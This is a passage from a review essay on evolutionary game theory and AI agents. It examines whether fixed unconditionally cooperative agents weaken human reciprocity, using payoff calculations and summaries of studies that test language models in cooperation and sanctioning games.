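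Newer versions in most model families had moved from image scoring towards simple standing, but later tests suggest that this shift is unreliable. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate players in a three-person public goods game. In their theory, the most robust rules let a good player withhold its contribution when even one of the other two is bad, although this also hurts the third. Given only the basic facts, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding almost regardless of the group members' reputations, much as image scoring does. When the prompt explained that withholding can be acceptable and that the aim was to resist free riders, the models approved of withholding more often against two bad players, but in only a minority of cases against one. Wei and colleagues call such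 models "overly forgiving" as judges of reputation.

Asking a model to promote cooperation may not help either. Pires and colleagues told some of their models that their ratings could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, and all of these models moved towards image scoring. Image scoring is sensible when people keep private ratings, but when ratings are public it penalises people who refuse to help cheats.

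## Fixed agents: why deployment differs from drift

Reciprocity can recover from drift because exploited unconditional cooperators (ALLC) become rarer, and defectors lose what they gained by exploiting them. Fixed agents don't become rarer, so defectors can keep exploiting them for as long as the owners keep the agents running.

Deployment is also much quicker than drift. Drift rarely produces enough unconditional cooperators in a population of reciprocators for defection to be advantageous, but a company could introduce that many with a single product launch.

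### An income that does not run out

Take a population in which a share a are fixed agents that always cooperate. The rest are people, of whom a share t reciprocate while the others defect. With the usual payoffs (b = 3, c = 1, d = 0.9), a reciprocator gets 20 from each agent and each fellow reciprocator and loses 1 to each defector. A defector gets 30 from each agent, 3 from each reciprocator and nothing from other defectors. On average they earn:

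reciprocator: 20a + (1 − a) × (20t − (1 − t))

defector: 30a + (1 − a) × 3t

For any b, c and d, reciprocators earn more than defectors when t exceeds

[c(1 − d) + c × a/(1 − a)] / [d(b − c)]

The first term in the numerator reflects the cost of trusting each defector once. The second reflects the cost of helping agents that would have cooperated anyway, and it grows quickly as agents become common. With d = 0.9, the share of people who must reciprocate is:

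| Fixed unconditional cooperators in the population | b = 1.5c | b = 3c | b = 10c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| **20%** | 78% | 19% | 4% |
| **40%** | impossible | 43% | 9% |
| **60%** | impossible | 89% | 20% |

With b = 3c, the requirement reaches 100% when agents make up 63% of the population. This is the limit found earlier for a lone defector.

If the agents reciprocate instead, a share of about 6% is enough for a person who starts reciprocating among defectors to earn more than the defectors do, even if no other person has started yet.

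The difference from drift is clearest in a mix of 30% reciprocators and 70% unconditional cooperators. When everyone could adapt, defectors who entered this mix rose to about 4% and then died out. If the unconditional cooperators are fixed agents, the first defector earns 21.9 and a reciprocator earns 20, so defection spreads among the people. Once all the people defect, each earns 21, and anyone who goes back to reciprocating earns 13.7.

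Even well below the 63% limit, fixed agents make it harder for cooperation to return after a collapse. Suppose 100 people all defect and one of them starts to reciprocate. People copy one another by the usual rule with β = 0.1 and never copy agents. The chance that reciprocity spreads to all 100 is:

| Agents alongside the 100 people | Chance that reciprocity takes over |
|---|---|
| **None** | 5% |
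| **25 unconditional cooperators** | 0.3% |
| **25 reciprocators** | 26% |

The 25 unconditional agents do much less harm by causing a collapse than they do after one. If everyone reciprocates, people must drift to 54 unconditional cooperators instead of 63 before a defector gains, so the chance that any one walk gets there rises from 1 in 63 to 1 in 54.

Owners may withdraw an agent that loses money. When the 100 people all defect, each of the 25 agents loses 4 per match on average. But agents cooperate with each other, so their results improve as they become more common. Once they exceed a third of the population, they make a profit even if every person exploits them. At 40% they earn 2 per match, so an owner who checks only whether the agent makes a profit would keep it, even though it would earn 20 if people reciprocated.

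Many agents can also change strategy at once. Han and colleagues point out that models usually treat artificial agents as independent, although real ones may belong to one company and coordinate their actions. If 40% of a population are agents that reciprocate, defection has no advantage even when no person reciprocates. If an update made those agents cooperate unconditionally, 43% of people would suddenly have to reciprocate to keep defection from being advantageous.

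All these figures assume that people and agents meet at random, that people treat both alike, and that people copy only other people. People who can recognise an agent may instead defect on agents and reciprocate with each other. If 20% of the population are agents, these people earn 22 per match instead of 20 and still cooperate with each other. The agents' owners then bear the whole loss.

### If people copy the agents

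Most models that favour unconditional agents drop the second assumption. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), for example, models Samaritan agents, which help everyone, and Discriminatory agents, which help only cooperators.

A defector earns c more than a cooperator no matter how many Samaritans there are. The agents change only whom people see when choosing someone to copy, which is why they worked best at low selection intensity.

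How many Samaritans it takes follows from a short calculation for a large population. When nearly everyone cooperates, a defector who looks around sees almost only cooperators. Of those cooperators, just the people, a share 1 − a of the population, can copy the defector in return. The copying rule makes a switch to the higher earner e^(βc) times as likely as a switch to the lower earner. Defectors therefore die out when (1 − a) × e^(βc) is less than 1, or when a exceeds

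1 − e^(−βc)

The general formula in the preprint reduces to the same expression. The preprint's simplified version, which is 1/(1 + e^(βc)) in these terms, does not follow from the general formula. It would mean that fewer Samaritans are needed when people follow earnings more closely, but the study's simulations show the opposite.

Discriminatory agents do change the payoffs, and cooperating earns more once their share exceeds c/b, whatever the selection intensity. With b = 3 and c = 1, the shares needed are:

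| Selection intensity β | Samaritan agents | Discriminatory agents |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 10% | 33% |
| **0.4** | 33% | 33% |
| **1** | 63% | 33% |
| **5** | 99% | 33% |

Discriminatory agents also have a weakness. They defect against defectors, so a defector never sees one cooperate, and some person has to try cooperation first.

Zimmaro and colleagues also found that cooperation rises if people can recognise an AI and ignore its earnings. In the formula, this happens because Samaritans earn less than defectors, so people who compare earnings are less likely to copy them. If people copy a Samaritan half the time regardless of its earnings, but still compare earnings with other people, the share needed at β = 5 falls from 99% to 66%.

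Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, had described the same effect for people who cooperate whatever it costs them, and gave military service and team sports as examples. In this model two cooperators earn 1 each, a player who defects on a cooperator earns T, and all other payoffs are 0. With y zealots for every ordinary player, everyone ends up cooperating if

T ≤ 1 + y/w

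where w, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of selection. One zealot for every 20 ordinary players is enough for temptations up to T = 1.5 when w = 0.1, but only up to 1.05 when w = 1. At full strength and T = 1.5, the zealots win over just 10% of the ordinary players. Masuda argues that selection among people is fairly weak, citing an experiment in which they failed to imitate the best performer about 30% of the time.

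Neither model contains any enforcement, so both test only whether a good example can replace it.

In the repeated game, the same copying weakens enforcement. If 25 unconditional agents join 100 people who all play tit-for-tat, and there are no defectors, everyone earns the same, and a person who compares earnings with an agent copies it half the time. The agents never copy anyone, so the share of reciprocators among the people, which would otherwise follow a random walk, tends to fall as people switch to unconditional cooperation. After about eight comparisons per person, on average, reciprocators fall below 46% of the people, and a defector who arrives then earns more than a cooperator. A steady supply of defectors would slow this decline, because people would see the agents earning less than reciprocators.

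Unconditional cooperators have little influence when players' choices depend strongly on earnings. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, replaced up to half of a randomly mixing population with zealots, who always cooperate. When the parameter for sensitivity to earnings was high (β = 10), ordinary players in the Prisoner's Dilemma kept defecting almost as much as before. But on networks where a few players have very many connections, cooperation rose noticeably once zealots exceeded about 25%.

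Bots can also reduce cooperation when people interact only with their neighbours. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (Si, He and colleagues, 2024) studies people and simple bots playing the Prisoner's Dilemma either with everyone or with eight neighbours on a grid. In randomly mixing populations, the bots increased cooperation when people imitated loosely, but left universal defection in place when people imitated strictly. On the grid, clusters of cooperators can support one another without bots if cooperation is valuable enough (b above about 8.7c in donation-game terms). Adding bots under those conditions reduced cooperation among people, probably because bots scattered across the grid give defectors payoffs that the clusters would otherwise have denied them.

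Where clusters could not survive on their own, bots hardly helped, and people cooperated less than 10% of the time even when half the population were bots. But this result depended on how people chose their moves. When each person cooperated with some probability and earned the payoff from the move they actually made, bots raised cooperation on the grid as well.

### When agents do people's share

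Whether fixed cooperators encourage or discourage others also depends on the game, and in particular on whether one player's cooperation makes another's more worthwhile.

In an ordinary public goods game, adding AI agents that always contribute does not change whether players contribute. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) simulated groups of five in which some of a player's partners were such agents. Players began contributing only when the pot multiplied contributions by about five, the size of the group, just as they did without agents. The result was the same when players could decide how their agents behaved, because they had the agents contribute and kept their own money.

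Agents that copied the player's own choice worked much better. If a share ρ of the other k players are such agents, contributing pays when the multiplier reaches

(k + 1)/(ρk + 1)

In the earlier example, where five players share a pot that triples, one in six of the other players would have to be a copying agent for a player to break even by contributing. The player's own contribution of 1 returns 0.6. The four others include two thirds of a copying agent on average, so the contributions that copy the player's return another 0.4. A fixed program can therefore sustain cooperation if the rule its designer gives it is conditional.

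Other games give people a reason to cooperate less when agents cooperate more. One is hawk-dove, in which two players want the same thing and each can yield, which counts as cooperation, or fight. A player does best by fighting if the other yields and yielding if the other fights. Cardillo and Masuda found that under strong selection, zealots who always yield made ordinary players yield less. Suppose yielding and fighting have equal payoffs when half of all players yield. If 20% of the population are agents that always yield, the payoffs are equal when only 37.5% of people yield, which keeps the total at 50%. Cardillo and Masuda compare this to vaccination, where people who always get vaccinated help protect others and so give them a reason not to get vaccinated.

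In the stag hunt, by contrast, cooperating is the better choice if enough others do. In simulations at β = 10, the other players hardly cooperated until zealots reached about 15%, and then almost all of them did. A company that wants everyone to adopt a shared standard may face this kind of game, and unconditionally cooperative agents could help bring that about.

Many group tasks resemble hawk-dove once they are nearly complete. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) models groups of six in which everyone risks losing everything unless at least three members contribute. A contribution costs a tenth of a player's endowment. Some members are fixed agents that contribute with a constant probability, and the rest adapt.

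When the risk was high, people contributed to make up for agents that rarely did, but stopped when the agents were reliable. In groups of two people and four agents, people never contributed, because their contributions could not change the outcome. Agents in this model either all contribute, which is already enough to reach the required three contributors, or all hold back, which leaves the two people one short.

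People lose nothing by not contributing if the agents always succeed. Problems arise when the agents are fairly reliable but sometimes fail. Suppose three people and three agents each have 10, a contribution costs 1, the risk of disaster is 90%, and the agents contribute 80% of the time.

| People who contribute | Each contributor expects | Each other person expects |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 8.2 |
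| **One** | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| **All three** | 9.0 | – |

All three people would be better off if they all contributed, but the first to contribute alone loses 1. This may explain why Terrucha and colleagues found lower success rates at high risk when agents were cooperative but not quite reliable.

The agents' effect also depends on whether they replace people or join them. Agents that replaced people in high-risk groups often lowered the success rate. Agents that joined a group always helped if the people could not have reached the target alone. If the people could have, the extra agents helped when the risk was low, but made no difference or did harm when it was high. The model shows how agents can displace contributions, but not how they affect sanctions, because nobody in it can punish free riders.

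### When people can refuse

Sanctions do appear in the models where people act on reputations, so the dilution can be calculated there. With b = 3 and c = 1, discriminators must make up more than a third of the population to earn more than defectors under three of the four common rating rules. If 20% of the population are fixed unconditional cooperators, that threshold equals 42% of the people. If 40% are, it equals 56%.

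Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated a population of 100 with public ratings, a small rate of mistakes and cooperation that gave a benefit twice its cost. Without artificial agents, most players defected under every rating rule. Four fixed discriminators were enough to raise cooperation sharply under simple standing and stern judging, and they also helped under image scoring. When the benefit was 1.1 times the cost, discriminators had to make up about 15% of the population, instead of about 5%, to raise cooperation.

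Agents that always cooperated had no comparable effect. Defectors exploited them, and cooperation among the adaptive players stayed largely unchanged. The population's overall cooperation rate rose only because it includes the agents themselves. In the same pair's later model with private ratings, unconditional agents lowered cooperation under two of the four rules.

Copying explains only part of the discriminators' success. When Pires and Santos prevented players from imitating agents, the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern. Discriminating agents also make discrimination more profitable for people, which Samaritan agents cannot do.

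The agents' effect also depends on how observers judge them. Discriminating agents that always had a good rating raised cooperation even under shunning, where ordinary discriminating agents did little. Agents that always had a bad rating helped in small numbers but did harm in large ones, because they refused to cooperate with each other and lowered other players' ratings.

The ultimatum game allows a direct comparison between an agent that sets an example and one that enforces a norm. A proposer offers a receiver a share of a sum, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. Refusing is a costly punishment, because a receiver who turns down a tenth of the sum loses that tenth and deprives the proposer of the other nine tenths. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models this game with 100 people in each role.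 Proposers offer either half or a tenth, and receivers either accept anything or insist on half.

Agents that refused low offers led people in both roles to play fairly. One agent was enough at β = 0.1, and about 58 at β = 100. Based on payoffs alone, a low offer earns less than a fair one when more than 44% of receivers refuse it. With 100 people who accept anything, that would take 80 agents. Fewer are enough partly because people in the model can copy the agents as well as each other.

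Agents that always offered half did much worse. At low selection intensity they made human proposers fair but made only some receivers strict, and at high intensity they had no effect. This is because strict and lenient receivers both get half from a generous agent, but lenient receivers also collect a tenth from every stingy person. Refusing low offers therefore never earns more than accepting them, however many generous agents there are. Generous agents could still replace some strict ones. At β = 100, a mix of 20 strict and 38 generous agents worked as well as 58 strict ones.

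Song and colleagues also tested proposers that offer half to receivers who would refuse a lower offer, and a tenth to everyone else. These agents worked better than either of the other types, especially at high selection intensity. They look less fair than agents that offer everyone half, but they make enforcing the norm profitable. If all 100 human proposers are stingy, strict receivers earn more than lenient ones once there are more than 25 of these agents. The model assumes that the agents know in advance who would refuse. In practice, a receiver might pretend to be strict, collect half from the agents and keep accepting low offers from everyone else.

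## Do language-model agents stop cooperating with exploiters?

Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) do damage by continuing to help partners who never help back. Nobody gives a language model an explicit strategy, so researchers have to test whether a particular model behaves this way. Most of the models they have tested instead cooperate less when a partner defects, and some exploit partners who always cooperate.

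### What a test needs

Researchers often let copies of one model play each other and count how often they cooperate. This method cannot identify an unconditional cooperator, because two tit-for-tat players also cooperate in every round.

A better test pairs the model with a partner scripted to defect and records what the model does next. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperated and with probability q after its partner defected. Each time the partner cooperates, it pays c and raises the agent's chance of cooperating in the next round by p − q. Cooperating is therefore the partner's better policy if

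p − q > c/(d × b)

which is 37 percentage points with b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.9. Tit-for-tat has a gap of 100 points and ALLC has a gap of zero. But an agent that always defects also has a gap of zero, and so does one that cooperates at random. A small gap shows that an agent fails to deter defection, and the agent is close to ALLC only if p and q are both high.

Another test is whether a model contributes when its contribution benefits nobody. Concern for others cannot explain such a contribution, so it is evidence of a fixed habit.

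### Cooperation after betrayal

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, mostly over ten rounds, against scripted partners and in many cases against each other. In the games about cooperation, some of them cooperated this often:

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
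| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 72.2% | 1.5% | 71 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 62.8% | 0.4% | 62 |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 10.5% | 2.8% | 8 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 14.3% | 22.2% | −8 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall cooperation rate of the 25 models, 71.5%, but it rarely cooperated with a partner that had just defected. At the response rates in the table, a steady defector in the running example would score about 4 per match against it, compared with 3 against tit-for-tat and 30 against ALLC. Partners do gain by defecting against the bottom three models, though not because these models are generous. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperate with anyone, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperates slightly more with partners that defect.

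These figures pool several games, so the 37-point limit applies to them only roughly. They also count every round that followed a defection, including long runs against partners that always defect, so a model may forgive a first defection more often than the table suggests. Affonso ran each pairing of a frontier model with a scripted partner only once per game.

Other experiments gave similar results. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) paired models with a partner that followed either a generous or an extortionate script for 20 rounds. Excluding variation due to the other factors tested, the partner's script explained 96% of the variation in Claude 3.5's cooperation, 72% in GPT-4o's and 32% in Gemini 2.0 Flash's, compared with 18% among people. The percentages may be higher for models partly because runs of one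 model vary less than people do. Cooperation by the newer Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 depended mainly on the partner's strategy and reputation.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent retaliated as soon as the experimenters made its partner defect, and stopped retaliating after one conciliatory move. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that when a partner changed strategy mid-game, models adjusted within a few rounds.

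Some models defect even against partners that never exploit them. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 play 30-round games against five scripts. In one game against ALLC, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. It usually worked out by the middle of the game that its partner was an unconditional cooperator, and kept defecting from then on. For this model at least, ALLC partners turn a cooperator into a defector, as premise 4 of the argument requires. The model also misjudged tit-for-tat: after a run of mutual defections, it increasingly took its partner for an unconditional defector and went on defecting.

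### Small models and extortion

The best evidence for excessive leniency comes from small models. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Two were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, and three were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Each model played 30-round games against two generous and two extortionate scripts.

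Their discrimination score is the model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. A second score, the drop after betrayal, is its cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after it cooperated and the partner defected. They also put the models into small societies, which supplied the last column here:

| Model | Discrimination | Drop after betrayal | Change in others' cooperation beside resilient cooperators |
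|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** (reasoning) | +0.53 | +0.93 | +14.2 points |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B** (reasoning) | +0.33 | +0.47 | +11.8 points |
| **Olmo-3-7B-Think** (reasoning) | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.9 points |
| **Gemma 3 12B** (instruction-tuned) | +0.07 | +0.14 | −8.9 points |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** (instruction-tuned) | −0.12 | −0.28 | −11.5 points |

The reasoning models average +0.29 on discrimination, while the instruction-tuned models average −0.03. Jung and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models as passively compliant and easy to exploit. Llama cooperated more often after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

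However, extortion is an odd test of this. The stronger of the two extortionate scripts often cooperates after the model cooperates, but never after it defects. Against that script, an agent that always cooperates earns about 1.9 points a round, and one that always defects earns 1. Cooperating also earns the most against the generous scripts. A player who understood all four scripts and cared only about its own score would therefore cooperate with all of them and score zero on discrimination. Refusing to be extorted is a sanction that lowers the model's own score, and a model that declines to impose it might still stop cooperating with a partner that always defects.

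In single-round games with strangers, the instruction-tuned models cooperated 37 percentage points more often with high-reputation partners than with low-reputation ones. The gap was 53 points for reasoning models. When the instruction-tuned models had no information about their partner, they cooperated only 20% of the time, though this figure comes from very few trials.

Qwen3-8B's discrimination rose from +0.53 to +0.80 with a one-sentence reminder that the best move for one round may not give the best total. Llama's score stayed slightly below zero with the same reminder.

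For the last column, Jung and colleagues formed societies of five copies of one model, in which every pair played ten rounds. In some societies, they told two of the five to be "resilient cooperators". The cooperation rate of the other three was on average 9 points higher than in societies without resilient cooperators for reasoning models, and 10 points lower for instruction-tuned ones.

The resilient cooperators were not ALLC. Their instructions told them to answer a defection with a mild and temporary punishment, such as defecting for one round. The fall may therefore be evidence that very cooperative agents lead others to defect, but it is not direct evidence about ALLC. The rise among reasoning models may also have occurred because the three reciprocated with two cooperative partners, while treating each other as before.

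### Contributions that help nobody

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five larger production models in a group game. Six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. In each round, a player can add 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the final total is below 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with a known probability. If the players reach the target in equal shares, each contributes 20 and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps all 40 unless the catastrophe strikes, so reaching the target gives the group a higher average payoff only when the risk is above 50%.

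For four of the models, each copy gave about 20 units at every risk above zero. Four of the five models still contributed when the risk was zero and contributing was pointless. The table shows the average contribution per player at zero risk and the model's contribution with five partners scripted to give nothing. With these partners, the target is out of reach after about six rounds.

| Model | Zero risk | Zero risk, told that only its own cash matters | Partners give nothing: while success is possible | Partners give nothing: once success is impossible |
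|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

Most of the four models that the first column alone would suggest contribute regardless of circumstances do respond to them, as the other columns show. An agent giving its usual 2 units a round would have given 12 by the end of round six. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna gave less than that, so they were already cutting back while success was possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite kept giving its usual amount and then stopped. For the four models other than Grok 4.20, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across the games with fixed-amount partners, while the risk level and its interaction with partner type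 explained at most 5%.

Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 are the exceptions. Qwen3-235B gave about 30 units when its partners gave nothing, more than the 18 it usually gave when playing with copies of itself. Grok 4.20 gave about 31 when its partners gave nothing, and it kept contributing heavily even when five generous partners had already filled the pool. Huynh and colleagues used versions of both models that do not reason at length before answering, which fits the pattern in SODE. Without that reasoning, the models may also have miscounted the pool, which players had to add up themselves.

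Generosity also made other models contribute less. When Grok 4.20 played five seats, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 10.5 units instead of its usual 20. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave less than 20, mainly because they stopped once the pool was full. This is sensible and resembles the compensation in the model by Terrucha and colleagues, where people stop contributing beside reliable agents. But GPT-5.6 Luna gave less even while the pool was short.

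If owners choose agents by their earnings, the most generous agents should disappear. Everyone in a group faces the same outcome, so whoever gives least earns most. Grok 4.20 earned less than every other model it shared a group with. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from mixed groups to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners.

In a population of six agents, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to the others in its group. It usually skipped the last round, often leaving the pool just short of the target. At a risk of 90%, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when a model was picked at random.

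In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, with a risk of 50% or 90%, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which gave its exact fair share. At a 10% risk, it still favoured Qwen3-235B. A model that makes its groups fail can beat the others in those groups, but in a larger population it also has to compete with members of groups that succeed. The outcome changed at a population of only seven or eight. The result does not hold under weak selection or if one of the candidate models is missing.

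### Strategies that models write

Another way to test models is the evolutionary tournament, which Willis and colleagues introduced in 2025 with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked a model to write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitudes, then turned the strategies into programs. The programs played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. In simulated populations of 12, strategies that earned more then replaced others until one attitude had taken over.

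Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated this with four newer models. Mutual cooperation pays 3 points a round, mutual defection pays 1, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5. The results with the standard prompt, equal starting numbers and no mistakes were:

| Model that wrote the strategies | Cooperative strategies cooperate with aggressive ones | Aggressive strategies cooperate with cooperative ones | Aggressive strategies earn from cooperative ones, per round | Populations taken over by aggressive strategies |
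|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 29.8% | 29.7% | 1.9 | 2% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 8.8% | 8.7% | 1.2 | 2% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 63.0% | 62.9% | 2.4 | 14% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2.6% | 2.5% | 1.1 | 2% |

The first two columns are almost identical. The cooperative strategies gave the aggressive ones about as much cooperation as they got from them, as tit-for-tat does. Against ALLC, which always cooperates, an opponent that always defected would have earned 5 a round, more than the 3 that cooperative strategies earn from each other. Cooperation did well in these tournaments because the strategies labelled cooperative cooperated only conditionally.

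In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran the same tournament with four Chinese models. The cooperative strategies from Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 again roughly matched the aggressive ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's were more lenient, cooperating with aggressive strategies 37% of the time and receiving cooperation 28% of the time. Aggressive strategies took over 9% of DeepSeek's populations, the most of the four, compared with 1% of Qwen3-Max's.

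Mistakes weakened the cooperative strategies, as they weaken tit-for-tat. When 10% of moves went wrong, aggressive strategies won more often for every combination of model and prompt that Zúñiga Bolívar tested in the first study. When aggressive strategies also started with eight of the 12 places, they won 52% to 77% of the time. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own strategies had a similar effect in populations without mistakes, raising aggressive takeovers from 2% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

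A model's developer does not reliably predict whether it will cooperate. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), which used a different kind of tournament, also found Gemini models aggressive and OpenAI's models cooperative. But Affonso's figures for GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash show the opposite pattern.

A model that writes a reciprocal strategy may not follow one when it has to choose each move. Huynh and colleagues separately asked their models which of two options would pay more. Three of the models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they contributed almost the same amount whatever the risk.

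Some evidence suggests that models remain cautious even when told to be kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had Kimi K2 agents write programs that could read their opponent's program before playing. Agents told to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone still relied heavily on countermeasures against exploitation.

### Wording, excuses and the length of the game

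Adding one sentence to the prompt can change a model's behaviour more than switching models does. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell from about half its endowment to almost nothing. Removing moral language, such as saying the group "must" reach its target, had little effect on most models. The pointless contributions therefore seem to come from how models fill in an unstated goal. An owner can often make an agent less generous by stating the goal.

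*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a test for such effects that keeps the payoffs fixed and varies the model's persona, the wording of the rules and the format of the history. One of the scripted partners always defects. The test records a defection whenever a model twice fails to give a readable answer, so a model with formatting problems would look less cooperative than it is.

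Most of these tests leave out persuasion, since a scripted defector offers no excuse. The customers who got discounts from Claude in Anthropic's shop argued for them. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) came closer to the shop's conditions. They told two copies of a model how the previous round had supposedly gone, let each apologise and offer compensation, and then asked for the next move.

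When one copy of a model had defected on another, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation between copies of GPT-5.5 and between copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not between copies of Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3. Mistral Large 3 often apologised after being exploited and then defected, even when its partner cooperated. A cheat can exploit an agent that accepts apologies if apologising carries no penalty. In the running example, a cheat who defects and apologises every round does better than an honest partner if the agent accepts more than 63% of the apologies. Compensation prevents this if the cheat gives up at least as much as it gained by defecting.

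Short games can mislead in both directions. If a model knows that round ten is the last, it may defect then because no rounds follow, not to retaliate. In Affonso's tests, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, compared with 10% to 20% among people in similar games. A partner who cooperated until the last round could therefore often exploit it once.

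Ten rounds may also be too few to reveal a return to leniency. In a 100-round test by Fontana and colleagues where defection was the expected response, Llama 2 began to defect after five to ten rounds. Given the whole history, it gradually returned to cooperating and did so fully after round 50, but it kept defecting when given only the last ten rounds.

Researchers have also tested newer models, but not with every method. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) includes a game in which agents give up individual reward to clean a river, which lets apples grow for everyone. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna cleaned less in later trials and earned less as a result. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its earnings high and had the most agents cleaning, although that number also fell. These results suggest that the two GPT-6 models are not unconditional cooperators. They don't settle whether Claude Opus 5.5 is one, because an agent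 that contributes only if enough others do could behave the same way.

### Which models fit the label

No model in these tests cooperated in every round regardless of what its partner did. The non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 came closest. It kept giving to partners who gave nothing, and its behavior hardly changed when its stated goal did. Qwen3-235B also gave to free riders but tended to stop in the last round. Llama 3.1 8B kept cooperating after betrayals, but only in games where stopping would have lost it points.

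Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 reciprocate rather than cooperate unconditionally, and the first two reciprocate strictly enough to protect more lenient partners. If everyone else in the running example responded as Claude Opus 4.6 did, a population could include 58% unconditional cooperators before steady defection became advantageous, only slightly less than the 63% with tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano are closer to unconditional defectors.

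Model size does not explain these differences. Qwen3-235B is far larger than Qwen3-8B but gave more to partners who gave nothing, while the smaller model withdrew cooperation sharply after betrayal. Extended reasoning is a more plausible explanation, but Olmo-3-7B-Think reasons and barely discriminated between partners, and GPT-4.1 reciprocated well although it is not a reasoning model.

Premise 1 is therefore too broad a claim about AI agents in general. It applies at most to particular models with particular instructions, and a company would have to test the model and instructions together against a partner that keeps defecting.

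## Do language-model agents pay to sanction?

An agent that always contributes can still enforce a norm by paying to fine those who don't. Premise 3 of the argument assumes that it won't pay. Several cooperative models from 2024 preferred rewards to fines, but nearly all the models in two 2026 benchmarks punished readily. In one of those benchmarks, and in several other experiments, fines did not raise contributions.

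### Joining the group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, each agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group whose members could not. Each agent then had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to its group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the members. Agents received another 20 tokens per round, which those in the sanctioning group could spend on sanctions. Spending one token either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away. Without sanctions, an agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

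The game follows a human experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, whose results are in the top row:

| Player | Mean contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward | Punishments per agent per round (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 18.3 | 93% at the end | near 0% at the end | 1.66 | – |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
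| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 2.6 |
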